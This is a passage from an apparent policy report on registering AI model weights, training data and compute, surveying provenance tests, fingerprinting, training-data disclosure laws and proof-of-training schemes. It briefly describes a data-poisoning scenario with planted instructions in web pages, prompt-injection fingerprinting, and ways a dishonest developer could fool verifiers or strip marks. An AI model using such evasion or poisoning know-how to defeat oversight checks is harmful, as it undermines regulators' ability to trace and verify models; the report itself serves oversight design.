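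The registry could also have listed the safeguards that distinguished Fable from Mythos. Commerce could then have ordered Anthropic to switch off Fable's cybersecurity functions and leave the rest running. This would have required some confidence in Anthropic's filters, which the government didn't have.

The records most useful for tracking weights, which are the file's hash, the number of copies, the list of custodians and the history of transfers, would have made no difference because nobody had stolen or moved the file. A record of training compute wouldn't have helped either, because the dispute was about whether the safeguards worked.

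Lutnick would also not have had to use better records if they had existed. He could have limited the order to the countries named in the regulation he relied on, but he chose to cover the whole world. Only a law can require a narrower order. The FRONTIER Act would at least require a finding of imminent catastrophic risk and put time limits on a suspension. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

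If the government brought back a licence for weights themselves, it would need the custody records that were no use in June. A developer would apply to send a particular version to a particular recipient, and the registry would record the file's hash and the new custodian. Officials could then check whether a known copy had a licence. If they found an altered copy on a server abroad, its hash would not match the record, so they would have to prove which model it came from before they could show that anyone had broken the law.

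## Can anyone prove which model a set of weights came from?

To trace an altered copy of a model, an official needs a test that shows whether one set of weights came from another. The best of these tests almost never wrongly match unrelated models, but they require weights or training records that the official may not be able to get.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash can identify an exact copy of a model's weights, but it can't show where an altered copy came from. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives a file containing only the word "hello" a code that begins 2cf24dba. If the H is capitalized, the code begins 185f8db3. If someone changed one of V4-Pro's weights in its last decimal place, the new hash would be no closer to the old one than the hash of an unrelated file.

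A hash also doesn't show who made a file. To show that, a developer can use a secret key to compute a digital signature from the hash, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer built a free tool for this through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Version 1.0 works with models of any format and size, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person checking a file specifies whose signature it should carry, and the tool reports whether the file matches the signature and the signer is the one expected.

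Nvidia has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF reports that Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, has also adopted the standard. Signing protects honest users from tampered files, but it helps less against theft because a model runs just as well without its signature. If a developer signed and dated each hash it registered, though, it couldn't later deny that a registered file was its own.

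### Comparing two sets of weights

The most convincing evidence that two models are related comes from the random numbers that training starts from. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing elements called hidden units, and the random start largely determines what each unit ends up computing. Further training adjusts the units but doesn't reorder them. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) pair every unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then measure how closely the pairing preserves the units' order.

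If the two models were trained from separate random starting weights, the pairing of their units is random. A random pairing of only ten units would be in perfect order about once in 3.6 million tries, and each of the relevant layers in Llama 3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 14,336 units. The test combines the results from the layers into a p-value, the probability of agreement at least this close if the models were independent.

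Zhu and colleagues ran their test on all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the design of Meta's Llama-7B. The 69 related pairs all had negligible p-values. One of the models was Llemma, which its developers made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as in its original training. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, came from Llama 2-70B.

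These p-values are exact only if both models have the same architecture and nobody has disguised the weights. A second test requires neither condition, but it has no mathematical guarantee. It gave every related pair a value of 2 × 10^-308 or less, about the smallest number the software could represent, and gave the 141 unrelated pairs values spread evenly between 0 and 1. It still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It could also show which layers Meta had kept from Llama 3.1-8B when it pruned that model (cut parts out of it) to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

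Zhu and colleagues looked for false alarms by training two models on the same data with the same method but different random starts, then comparing them at four points in training. At one of those points, the second test gave a p-value of 0.027, which would count as a match at the 5% threshold common in science. Chance produces a value that low about once in 37 tries, so an authority should use a far stricter threshold. Related models produce such small values that a stricter threshold would miss almost none of them.

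The test can't distinguish a model's parent from its child, or from a sibling that shares the same ancestor. It also classifies a distilled model as unrelated to its teacher, because the student starts from its own random weights.

Other methods reduce a model to a short fingerprint that a registry could store in place of the weights. The fingerprint in *SELF* (2025) contains about a thousand numbers and matched pruned models and a merged model to their originals. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares patterns of attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate each word to earlier ones. Similarity to the original stayed at 0.9879 or higher (out of 1) after every kind of pruning tried, while two older parameter-based fingerprints collapsed under aggressive pruning. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports similarity close to 1 for all the fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B it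 examined.

Some fingerprints are less durable. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model by the internal signal that accompanies its refusal of a harmful request. Across 76 derivatives of seven models, this fingerprint held up after fine-tuning, merging and storage at lower precision, but pruning and distillation weakened it considerably. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) also found that heavy pruning hid a model's origin, though pruning that much made the model much less useful.

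### Two accusations in South Korea

A similarity score means little until someone has measured how similar unrelated models are. On 1 January 2026 Seokhyun Ko, the head of PsionicAI, accused the Korean company Upstage of building its Solar Open 100B from a Chinese model, Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air. Upstage was competing in a government project that required teams to train their models from scratch. Ko cited a 96.8% similarity between the two models' LayerNorm parameters, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. The next day Upstage disclosed its entire training record in a YouTube livestream, and its chief executive explained that these parameters look alike in almost any language model. Ko apologised on 3 January.

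Naver Cloud, a competitor in the same project, faced a similar accusation that turned out to be true. Lee (2026), in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, reported that the part of Naver's model that processes images was 99.51% similar to the equivalent part of Alibaba's Qwen. Naver admitted using the Qwen component. Asia Business Daily reported that the government's rule allowed teams to use open-source designs if they reset the weights and retrained them on their own data, but Naver had used Qwen's weights unchanged. The government eliminated Naver on 15 January, subject to a ten-day period for objections.

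The two scores look similar, but one was worthless as evidence. The government's rule is a good legal definition of independence because it requires a random start, which is exactly what Zhu and colleagues test for.

### Comparing only the answers

Investigators often can't get a suspect model's weights and can only send it prompts. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena give the same random prompts to the suspect, its possible parent and a set of unrelated control models, then count how often the first token of the suspect's answer matches that of each other model. They conclude that the suspect and the possible parent are related if the two match significantly more often than the suspect matches any control.

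They tried this on over 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the matches the test reported were correct, and it found 80–90% of the derivatives. Using more prompts found more derivatives but also increased the share of false matches. This is because the test measures resemblance, and two models trained on similar data can resemble each other without being related. Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random, the share of correct matches fell to 55% in one collection of models and below 10% in a more varied one.

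Zhu and colleagues found evidence of the same weakness. CodeLlama is a programming model that Meta made from Llama 2, but its outputs differed more from Llama 2's than the outputs of two unrelated models did.

Many services also add randomness to their answers. *DistDNA* (Hu, Yu et al., 2026) found that changing the randomness setting can alter a model's answers as much as swapping the model. The method therefore collects four answers to each of 20 prompts and compares their spread with reference answers from 115 known models. It named the right model 81% of the time, or 90% with a trained classifier. But the tests included only models on that list. In a registry, a method that always picks the nearest entry would attribute every unregistered model to some registered developer.

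Carefully chosen prompts identify a model's derivatives better than random ones. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) identified more than 90% of the derivatives of five models, with almost no false alarms, when the tester could see token probabilities as well as text. *Stemma* (2026) needs only ordinary text from the suspect model, plus token probabilities from the original, which the original's developer can supply. Both *Stemma* and Nikolić and colleagues assume that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade the test, so their error rates are a reasonable guide for careless or honest users but probably too low for thieves.

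*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that lists every likely relative of a model at a chosen level of confidence, instead of only the closest match. This suits merged models, which have several parents.

Regulators may also need to check that a hosted service is running the model its developer registered. Ordinary test scores are poor evidence of this. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026), researchers secretly replaced the declared model with an older one, and the pass rate on a standard test stayed at 100%. With prompts designed to identify models, they picked the right one out of three 76.7% of the time, which is much better than guessing but too unreliable to support a fine.

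### Traces of the training order

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's outputs can contain evidence of its origin that similar training data can't explain. Developers normally shuffle their training data, and a model is slightly better at predicting passages from late in training than passages from early on. The tester measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each passage in a sample, and checks whether it rises with the passage's position in the original developer's training order. Another developer training on the same text would have shuffled it differently, so an unrelated model should show no correlation.

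The correlation is usually only between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes unmistakable with enough passages. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of research models with public training data. The p-value was around 10^-8 or lower in all but six cases. Some of the models were simple merges, made by averaging several fine-tuned versions. The three weakest results came from models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text.

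The test also works on services that return only text, though it takes more effort. A variant needs nothing from the suspect model except a sample of its text. It gave a typical p-value of about 0.001 on 640 tokens, about a page, from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. That would be far too weak for an accusation, and to get this result the tester must retrain part of the original model on reshuffled data.

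The main drawback is that the tester needs the original developer's training data in the order it was used, which many developers won't disclose. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. A registry could also keep a sealed copy of that partial record.

### Marks planted in advance

A developer can prepare for theft by planting a mark in the model, usually by training it to give an odd answer to a secret prompt. Anyone who knows the prompt can then test a suspect model by typing it into an ordinary chat window. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) showed that three organisations could mark the same model one after another and all three marks still worked. This would be useful for tracking custody, because a developer that put a different mark in each partner's copy could tell from a leaked file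 which partner had lost it.

The difficulty is making marks last. The 2024 paper reported that its marks survived fine-tuning perfectly. *KinGuard* (2026) later found that one version of them was unreliable after fine-tuning, and that merging the model with another quickly erased them. Fine-tuning completely erased a rival method's marks. KinGuard's own marks worked nearly every time after merging. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its marks survived fine-tuning and storage at lower precision. In *EverTracer* (2025), 72% of the marks still responded after one type of pruning and fewer than 30% after three others. In each case the inventors tested their own method, and it is worth waiting for independent results because the 2024 marks did worse when another team tested them.

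The developer must add marks before the model leaves its control, and a secret prompt disclosed as evidence in one case may be useless in the next.

### Tests for distillation

Because a distilled model has none of its teacher's weights, investigators must test the student's answers for the teacher's influence. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) names a teacher only if two separate sets of prompts both give a significant result and point to the same teacher. *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study, trains one group of comparison models on the teacher's answers and another group without them, then calculates which group the suspect resembles more. Its scores separated the two groups completely.

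*Watermark Basins* (2026) relies on a watermark, a faint statistical pattern in the teacher's text that a student picks up in training. It tested 1,000 watermark keys on models that had not learned from the teacher, and the false alarm rate matched the rate its threshold was supposed to allow. Few papers on distillation check their false alarm rates so thoroughly.

Even a conclusive result wouldn't prove a breach of custody. It would show that the student learned from the teacher's answers, which the student's developer might have bought as a customer or collected from public websites without knowing where they came from.

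### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a structured list of what went into a model, such as datasets, earlier models and software. Maruseac (2025), of Google's open-source security team, proposes combining these lists with signatures and developers' published summaries of their models. Someone who discovered a poisoned dataset could then look up every model trained on it. The field for earlier models in the European documentation form could serve a similar purpose.

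A signed list is by far the easiest way to trace a family of models if developers tell the truth. The signature proves who issued the list and that nobody has changed it since, but the list can be wrong even when the developer is honest. For example, the documentation for pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use, says its developers trained it on data with the duplicates removed. When Kuditipudi and colleagues applied their test, they found strong evidence (a p-value of 10^-60) that the developers had used the version with duplicates. Proving what data a model learned from is usually much harder.

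The methods compare as follows.

| Method | What the tester needs | Errors | After fine-tuning | After merging | After pruning | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash or signature | The file and the registered hash | Practically none | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Comparison of weights | Both sets of weights, or a fingerprint of each | Best test found all 69 related pairs; the threshold sets the false alarms | Works | Usually works | Usually works | Fails |
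| Comparison of answers | Answers from the suspect, the original and unrelated models | 5–10% of matches wrong; 10–20% of derivatives missed | Usually works | Less certain | Some methods weaken | Needs a special test |
| Training order | Ordered training data and many answers from the suspect | p-value around 10^-8 or lower in all but six of over 40 cases | Usually works | Works on averaged models | Untested | Untested |
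| Planted mark | A secret prompt and the suspect's answer | Vary widely | Depends on the mark | Depends on the mark | Often weakens | Needs a watermark made for it |
| Bill of materials | The developer's own list | Depend on the developer's honesty and care | Only if the new developer updates it | Same | Same | Same |

### Screening ten thousand models

Suppose an authority screens a public site for derivatives of a stolen model, using a test with a false-positive rate of 1%. If the site hosts 10,000 unrelated models and ten real derivatives, and the test finds nine of the derivatives, it will also flag about 100 unrelated models. Each of the roughly 109 flagged models then has only about a 1-in-12 chance of being a derivative.

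The number of false matches rises as the registry grows. Checking 10,000 models against 50 registered ones takes 500,000 comparisons, which would produce about 5,000 false matches. The 90–95% success rate that Nikolić and colleagues report doesn't contradict this, because most of the models they tested were derivatives. In the larger of their two collections, 383 of the 531 models were.

A stricter threshold solves the problem if the p-values are sound. At a threshold of 10^-8, half a million comparisons would produce 0.005 false matches on average. Comparisons of weights and tests of training order can meet that standard. Comparisons of answers mostly can't, because many of their errors come from real resemblance between unrelated models, and a stricter threshold doesn't remove those errors.

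The authority could therefore find suspects with a low-resource test of their models' answers, then check them with a test of the weights. If it obtained the weights of all 109 suspects and set the second test's false-positive rate at one in a million, it would have about a 1-in-10,000 chance of wrongly accusing any of the 100 innocent developers.

### What an enforcement case would need

American courts decide most civil cases by whether a claim is more likely true than not, and criminal cases by whether any reasonable doubt remains. A p-value can't be converted directly into either standard. A p-value of 10^-8 means that unrelated models would almost never match so closely, so it is excellent evidence that the models are related. It is much weaker evidence of wrongdoing, because the accused may have a licence, or both models may descend from the same open-weight model.

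A match based on answers should be enough to open an inquiry and demand weights or training records, but not to impose a penalty. For an altered copy, a fine or prosecution should require:

- a comparison of weights or a test of training order, with a threshold fixed in advance
- results from unrelated models of the same design, to show what an innocent score looks like
- a check against published models, to rule out a common ancestor
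- a repeat of the test by a second laboratory
- separate evidence that the accused obtained or transferred the weights without permission

The accused also needs access to the evidence and time to answer it. Upstage cleared its name in two days because it had kept its training records and was willing to show them. An innocent company with poorer records might have no way to prove its innocence, so the burden of proof should stay with the authority.

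*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) showed that a dishonest developer could produce convincing evidence that someone else's independent model was a copy of its own. *FIT-Print* (2025) explains that depositing a dated fingerprint with a trusted third party stops a developer from inventing one later to fit a rival's model. A registry could easily provide this service. The date doesn't help if the developer designed the fingerprint from the start to match many models, so the authority should choose the tests itself and try every deposited fingerprint on unrelated models before accepting it.

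A defence lawyer could also question whether the tests work on frontier models. The largest models that Zhu and colleagues compared had 70 billion parameters, and the largest in the training-order study had 12 billion. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. The reasoning behind the tests doesn't depend on model size, but an authority should have results from models about as large as V4-Pro before it brings its first case.

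The hardest case is one where a suspect runs an altered copy abroad and refuses to hand over the weights. The test of training order would then provide the best evidence, since all it needs from the suspect is the model's outputs. The test would work only if the original developer had kept its training data in the order it was used, which no existing registry asks developers to do.

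## Could training data be registered too?

The best test for tracing an altered model abroad works only if the original developer has kept its training data in order, so a registry of weights would benefit from some record of that data. People also want such records for other purposes, and each purpose needs a different kind of record. Authors and other rights holders want to know whether a developer used their work, so that they can ask for payment or object. Investigators want to trace an ability or a fault in a model back to the data behind it. Security officials want to keep a small amount of dangerous data, such as some research on viruses, away from people who might train a model on it.

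| Purpose | What the record must contain | Who needs to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Informing and paying rights holders | Sources, by website, publisher or work | The public |
| Tracing abilities and faults | Exact version of each dataset, how the developer processed it, and when the model trained on it | Investigators |
| Restricting dangerous data | Everyone who holds a listed dataset, and every transfer | The authority |

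The disclosure laws passed so far mainly serve rights holders.

### Europe's public summaries

The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data behind every general-purpose model they release in Europe, including open-weight models. The duty began in August 2025, with two more years for older models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form, which requires much more detail about some sources than others:

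- **Public datasets:** the name of each one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images
- **Web pages the developer collected:** the names of its crawlers (the programs that copy pages), the dates, and the top 10% of website domains by amount of content
- **Data licensed from rights holders:** whether there is any, and of what type
- **Other private datasets:** names if they are already public, otherwise a general description
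- **User data:** whether the developer used any, and from which services
- **Generated data:** the names of any models on the market that produced it

To protect trade secrets, the form leaves out the exact mix of sources and gives the total size only in broad bands. A model trained on 2 billion tokens of text and one trained on 9 trillion would fall in the same band. The AI Office can fine a developer for a poor summary, but it won't check whether the developer used a particular book or article. The owner of a website too small to be on the list can ask the developer directly, but the developer doesn't have to answer.

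Developers were slow to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four summaries in January 2026, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The summary from Apertus, a Swiss public project, scored highest on the paper's 242-question assessment.

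Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement on 2 August. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 by 7 August (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). None named the websites the developer had crawled. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not say which version, so nobody could look up which pages it contained.

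The AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, and 46 models still lack one. The leading American developers mostly get a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and DeepSeek-V4 gets a D+ for both. These grades are stricter than the law because the scoring method treats optional fields as compulsory. But the list of domains is required, and a summary without it is much less useful to a website owner.

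The grades also depend on where the data came from. Bria, an image company that trains only on licensed data, scored well partly because the form requires little information about licensed data.

The summaries may improve now that the AI Office has sent its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates to 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission was asking about copyright as well as security.

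### California's AB 2013 and the CLEAR Act

California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it covers anyone who makes or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in the state. Developers must post information about their training data in 12 categories. These include the data's sources and volume, the period it covers, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, according to ConductAtlas' *California AB 2013 AI Training Data Transparency*.

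Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the law requires only "high-level" information and doesn't define the term. The law also sets no specific penalty. According to Goodwin (2026), OpenAI responded with a short summary that touched on all 12 categories, and Anthropic with a more structured document. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that both gave general descriptions without details of individual datasets.

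xAI sued California shortly before the law took effect, arguing among other things that it would expose trade secrets. AI CERTs' *California’s Data Transparency Law* says that a federal judge refused to block enforcement. The trade-secret argument is hard to square with what OpenAI and Anthropic published, since neither gave away much.

A US Senate bill, the Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting (CLEAR) Act, would come closer to a registry. Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced it on 10 February 2026. According to *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Creators' Work* (2026), from Schiff's office, developers would have to file a notice with the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, before releasing a generative model to the public. The notice would contain a "sufficiently detailed summary" of all the copyrighted works in the training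 data. The Copyright Office would publish the notices in an online database. Developers who failed to file would face civil penalties. The rules would also apply to models already on the market.

A single database would spare rights holders the search that the Dublin researchers had to make. But "all copyrighted works" would include nearly every web page in a corpus, because American law protects most writing from the moment somebody writes it down. A full list would run to billions of entries, and a summary short enough to read might not show a particular novelist whether their work was used. A search tool that let authors look up their own work would help them more than a list or a summary.

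### Tracing a fault to its source

Suppose somebody plants false instructions in a few thousand web pages, and a model trained on the web later behaves oddly. An investigator needs to know whether the developer copied those pages before or after the instructions were added, whether its filters removed them, and which stage of training used them. A public summary that names Common Crawl without a version doesn't contain any of this information.

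*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that no training dataset should enter a registry without a datasheet, a structured document that explains the dataset's purpose, contents, collection and cleaning methods, and suitable uses. Datasheets would describe in detail the datasets listed in a model's bill of materials.

The European form helps with faults that pass from one model to another, because it lists the models that generated training data and any model the developer modified. The rest of the information is too detailed and sensitive to publish. The developer could keep it and give it to investigators on request, as companies do with financial records.

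### Keeping dangerous data out of training

Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, consider how governments could use data to control what models are able to do. They begin with the reasons this is difficult. Many people can use the same data at once, it is often hard to keep anyone out, copying is easy, and models can increasingly generate more of it. Their main proposals apply to different points in the supply of data:

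- People who produce data would plant canary tokens in it. A canary token is a unique string of characters, and a model that can complete one has probably trained on the data.
- Developers would filter dangerous material out of their training data.
- Developers and data vendors would report their datasets to the authorities.
- Anyone holding sensitive datasets, or the software that generates them, would have to secure them better.
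- Data vendors would have to check who their customers are.

These proposals matter most for hazardous biological data, such as measurements showing which genetic changes make a virus more dangerous. A model doesn't need much compute to learn from such data. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that even fairly small models can match larger ones when their training data is specific enough. The American order of 2023 set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but a smaller specialised model would still have fallen below it. A rule about the data would apply regardless of the model's size.

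Registering training data could work for new experimental results that only a few laboratories hold. The Federal Select Agent Program already records who holds certain pathogens in the United States, and officials could ask the same laboratories to list dangerous datasets and get approval before sharing them. Approved researchers could use the data on the laboratory's own computers, much as customers use a hosted model without receiving its weights.

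Registration couldn't work for results already in public journals and databases. Filtering is more useful for those results because it keeps the knowledge out of a well-behaved developer's model, though someone who obtains the weights could restore it with further training. Canary tokens are also weak against a determined opponent, who can search for odd strings and delete them.

Small datasets are also easy to steal. If outgoing data were limited to 10 megabits per second, stealing a 2-terabyte model would take 18 days, but stealing a 1-gigabyte dataset would take only 13 minutes. The dataset's custodian would have to rely on controlling who can open the file.

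### Committing to a corpus without revealing it

A developer can register a corpus without showing it to anyone by using a structure called a Merkle tree:

1. The developer splits the corpus into documents and computes a hash of each.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and computes a hash of each pair, then does the same with the results until only one hash is left.
3. It files this last hash, called the root, with the registry, which dates it.
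4. To open one document later, the developer hands over the document and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The inspector recomputes the path to the top and checks that it ends in the registered root.

With a common hash function, the root is 32 bytes long, however big the corpus is. Checking one document out of a billion against the root takes about 30 neighbouring hashes, which total less than a kilobyte. If the developer has altered, removed or added any document since filing the root, a root recomputed from the current corpus won't match the filed one.

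The inspector should choose which documents to open, because a dishonest developer would choose innocent ones. If 1% of the documents broke a rule, a random sample of 500 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. If only one document in a million broke a rule, the inspector would need to open about 3 million to have a 95% chance of finding one. Sampling is therefore good for checking a claim like "a third of this corpus is computer code", but poor for finding one pirated novel or a small set of virus data.

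The root also doesn't prove that the model learned from the corpus. A developer could commit to a harmless set of encyclopedias and train on something else.

### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to link a training corpus to a model's weights. The developer gives a verifier the training data, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The verifier then tests whether that data could have produced those checkpoints. Repeating the whole training run would be the surest test, but a government that did this for every model would need as much compute as all the developers combined.

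The scheme first ties the training run to the data. The developer computes a number called a seed from the hashes of all the documents:

seed = H(H(document 1), H(document 2), …, H(last document), r)

H is the hash function, and r is a random number that lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines both the random starting weights and the order of the documents. This stops a dishonest developer from working backwards from finished weights to a false but plausible training history, because changing one character in one document would change the starting weights and completely change the order. Choi and colleagues suggest using a Merkle tree here so that the developer can reveal only part of the data.

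Next, the verifier looks for signs that the model has just seen the documents it was supposed to see. A model is briefly better at predicting text it has recently trained on. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the verifier calculates:

memorisation = average prediction error of W on text kept out of training − prediction error of W on d

This number should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. The verifier can check a random 1% of the documents in each stretch of training, which takes about 1.3% of the original run's compute. If a stretch looks suspicious, the verifier reruns it from the checkpoint at its start and sees whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. The two won't match exactly, because chips introduce tiny random differences.

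Choi and colleagues tried this mainly on GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens with 18 checkpoints. They also tested published checkpoints of three Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. They then played the part of a dishonest developer:

| Deception | What gave it away |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one training run to the end of another | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of earlier documents after the join |
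| Inventing checkpoints in between to smooth over the jump | The invented checkpoints had not memorised the right documents |
| Claiming more data than the model trained on | Too many documents showed no jump in memorisation, even with only 5% of the data missing |
| Adding secret data to one stretch of training | An unusually large change in the weights, confirmed by repeating the stretch |

Secret additions are the most worrying deception for anyone trying to restrict dangerous data, and the hardest to catch. The memorisation check misses them because the verifier can't test documents it doesn't know about. In the experiment, the secret data was either an extra 50% from the same source or an extra 5% of computer code, and repeating the stretch of training exposed both. But Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition in a few stretches could go undetected, and that the method can't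 yet detect copyright violations.

The problem is worse for frontier models. If V4-Pro's developer had saved 1,000 checkpoints, each stretch between checkpoints would contain 33 billion tokens, and a 5% addition would be 1.65 billion. A hazardous dataset of 100 million tokens would be only 0.3% of a stretch. The method is therefore much better at confirming what most of a corpus contained than at ruling out a small dangerous part.

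The compute needed for verification also grows with the model. For V4-Pro, 1.3% of the pre-training compute is about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the threshold at which European law normally starts treating a model as general-purpose. A state could afford that much compute for a few models, but the verifier would also need suitable chips to repeat parts of the run, and it would have to guard every checkpoint it received as another copy of valuable weights. Choi and colleagues suggest the developer could hand over only hashes and bring the data and weights to a sealed computing cluster that both sides trust.

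Kuditipudi and colleagues' test of training order, published two years later, requires much less from the developer, because the verifier needs the ordered data but no checkpoints. It can support a claim that a model was trained on a particular corpus, but it doesn't show that the model was trained on nothing else. An authority could use it as a routine check and keep the more demanding scheme for disputes.

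### Web pages, generated text and private data

Web pages change and disappear, so the developer's copy is the only record of what the crawler collected, and a list of addresses can't replace it. To open a document later, the developer must have kept the text. At four bytes per token, the 33 trillion tokens that V4-Pro trained on would fill about 130 terabytes, and storing them would be a small expense for a company that can afford the training run.

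Generated data is harder to commit to. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training text during training, so the developer can't hash it in advance. Choi and colleagues say their scheme doesn't cover this kind of training, which developers now use heavily. A developer could still save the text and file a new root every day. This would stop it from changing its records later, but not from choosing text to fit a false training history before filing. Thakur and Hausenloy warn in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data* that generated data could weaken controls on compute as well as on data. Restricting a dataset achieves little if a model can generate a good substitute for it.

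Data bought under contract is the easiest to track because the contract already names the seller, the buyer and the dataset. It often also limits what the buyer may do with the data. Confidentiality is the obstacle, and it is why the European form requires so little about licensed data. An authority could ask for a private list of suppliers without publishing prices or terms.

European law sometimes entitles people to have their personal data erased, while a verifier wants the corpus kept intact. A Merkle tree helps because the developer can delete a document and keep its hash, which leaves the root unchanged. Nobody could inspect a deleted document, so the developer should record the reason for each deletion. Someone who guessed the contents of a short document could confirm the guess from its hash. To prevent this, the developer should add a secret random number to each document before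 hashing it, and delete the number along with the document.

Trade secrecy is a reasonable objection to publishing a corpus in detail, but a weak objection to registering a root, because competitors learn nothing from it. It is a stronger objection to letting inspectors open documents, because the choice and mixture of data can be among a developer's most valuable secrets. Inspectors could examine the documents at the developer's premises and report only whether its claims were true.

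### Can a corpus have a custodian?

A frontier corpus as a whole can't be a controlled asset the way unpublished weights can. The registry could identify it by its root and name the developer as its custodian. But a rival doesn't need the developer's copy, because it can download most of the same pages and buy many of the same books. Stealing 130 terabytes would take 12 days even at 1 gigabit per second, and much of what the thief got would already be public. The developer's filtering and selection are worth protecting as trade secrets, but requiring a permit for every transfer would do little for public safety.

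A small private dataset can be a controlled asset while few people hold it. A laboratory with unpublished virus measurements can name everyone who has a copy, ask permission before sharing it and report a theft, much as a developer can with unpublished weights. A thief can make the dataset harder to recognise by reordering the rows or rounding the numbers, which changes its hash. Once somebody publishes the dataset, the list of custodians is useless, as it would be for published weights.

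A registry could therefore treat a model's main corpus differently from a short list of hazardous datasets. For the main corpus, the developer would file a root, a datasheet for each large dataset and a promise to keep the data in training order for a fixed number of years. For the hazardous datasets, the authority would record every holder and approve every transfer. Neither record would reveal a developer who trained in secret and filed nothing. *The Conscience Fallacy* argues that records of compute could help detect such a developer, because large-scale training is hard to hide, although they would not show which data the developer used.

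## What can records of computing power reveal?

A developer who trains a model in secret can leave the weights and data out of its filings, but it still needs thousands of chips, a building to house them and electricity to run them. If officials knew how many chips a developer had, they could estimate how much training it could do and compare that with the models it had declared. A registry could then check those declarations without relying on the developer's honesty.

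### Why chips are easier to track than models

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, make the standard case for governing AI through compute. It rests on four properties:

- **Detectability:** training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, usually in a large data centre that uses a lot of power.
- **Excludability:** whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip working for one customer can't do another's work at the same time.
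- **Quantifiability:** an inspector can count chips and look up how fast each type runs.
- **Concentrated supply:** when the paper appeared, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips. It relied on machines that only the Dutch company ASML built. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), the main type of AI chip.

Sastry and colleagues also rate data and trained models on these properties:

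| Property | Chips | Data | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | High |

Trained models get one high rating because few companies can make frontier models. The "medium" rating for excludability is fair until the weights are published, but much too high after that.

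By one estimate, only about 140 data centres drew more than 100 megawatts in 2023, so there were few sites to watch. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though they know of no AI supercomputer hidden underground. Satellite photographs can't show which models are running in a building, or whether the chips are doing AI work. To find out, officials need records from the people who own, rent out and use the chips.

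### A register of chip owners

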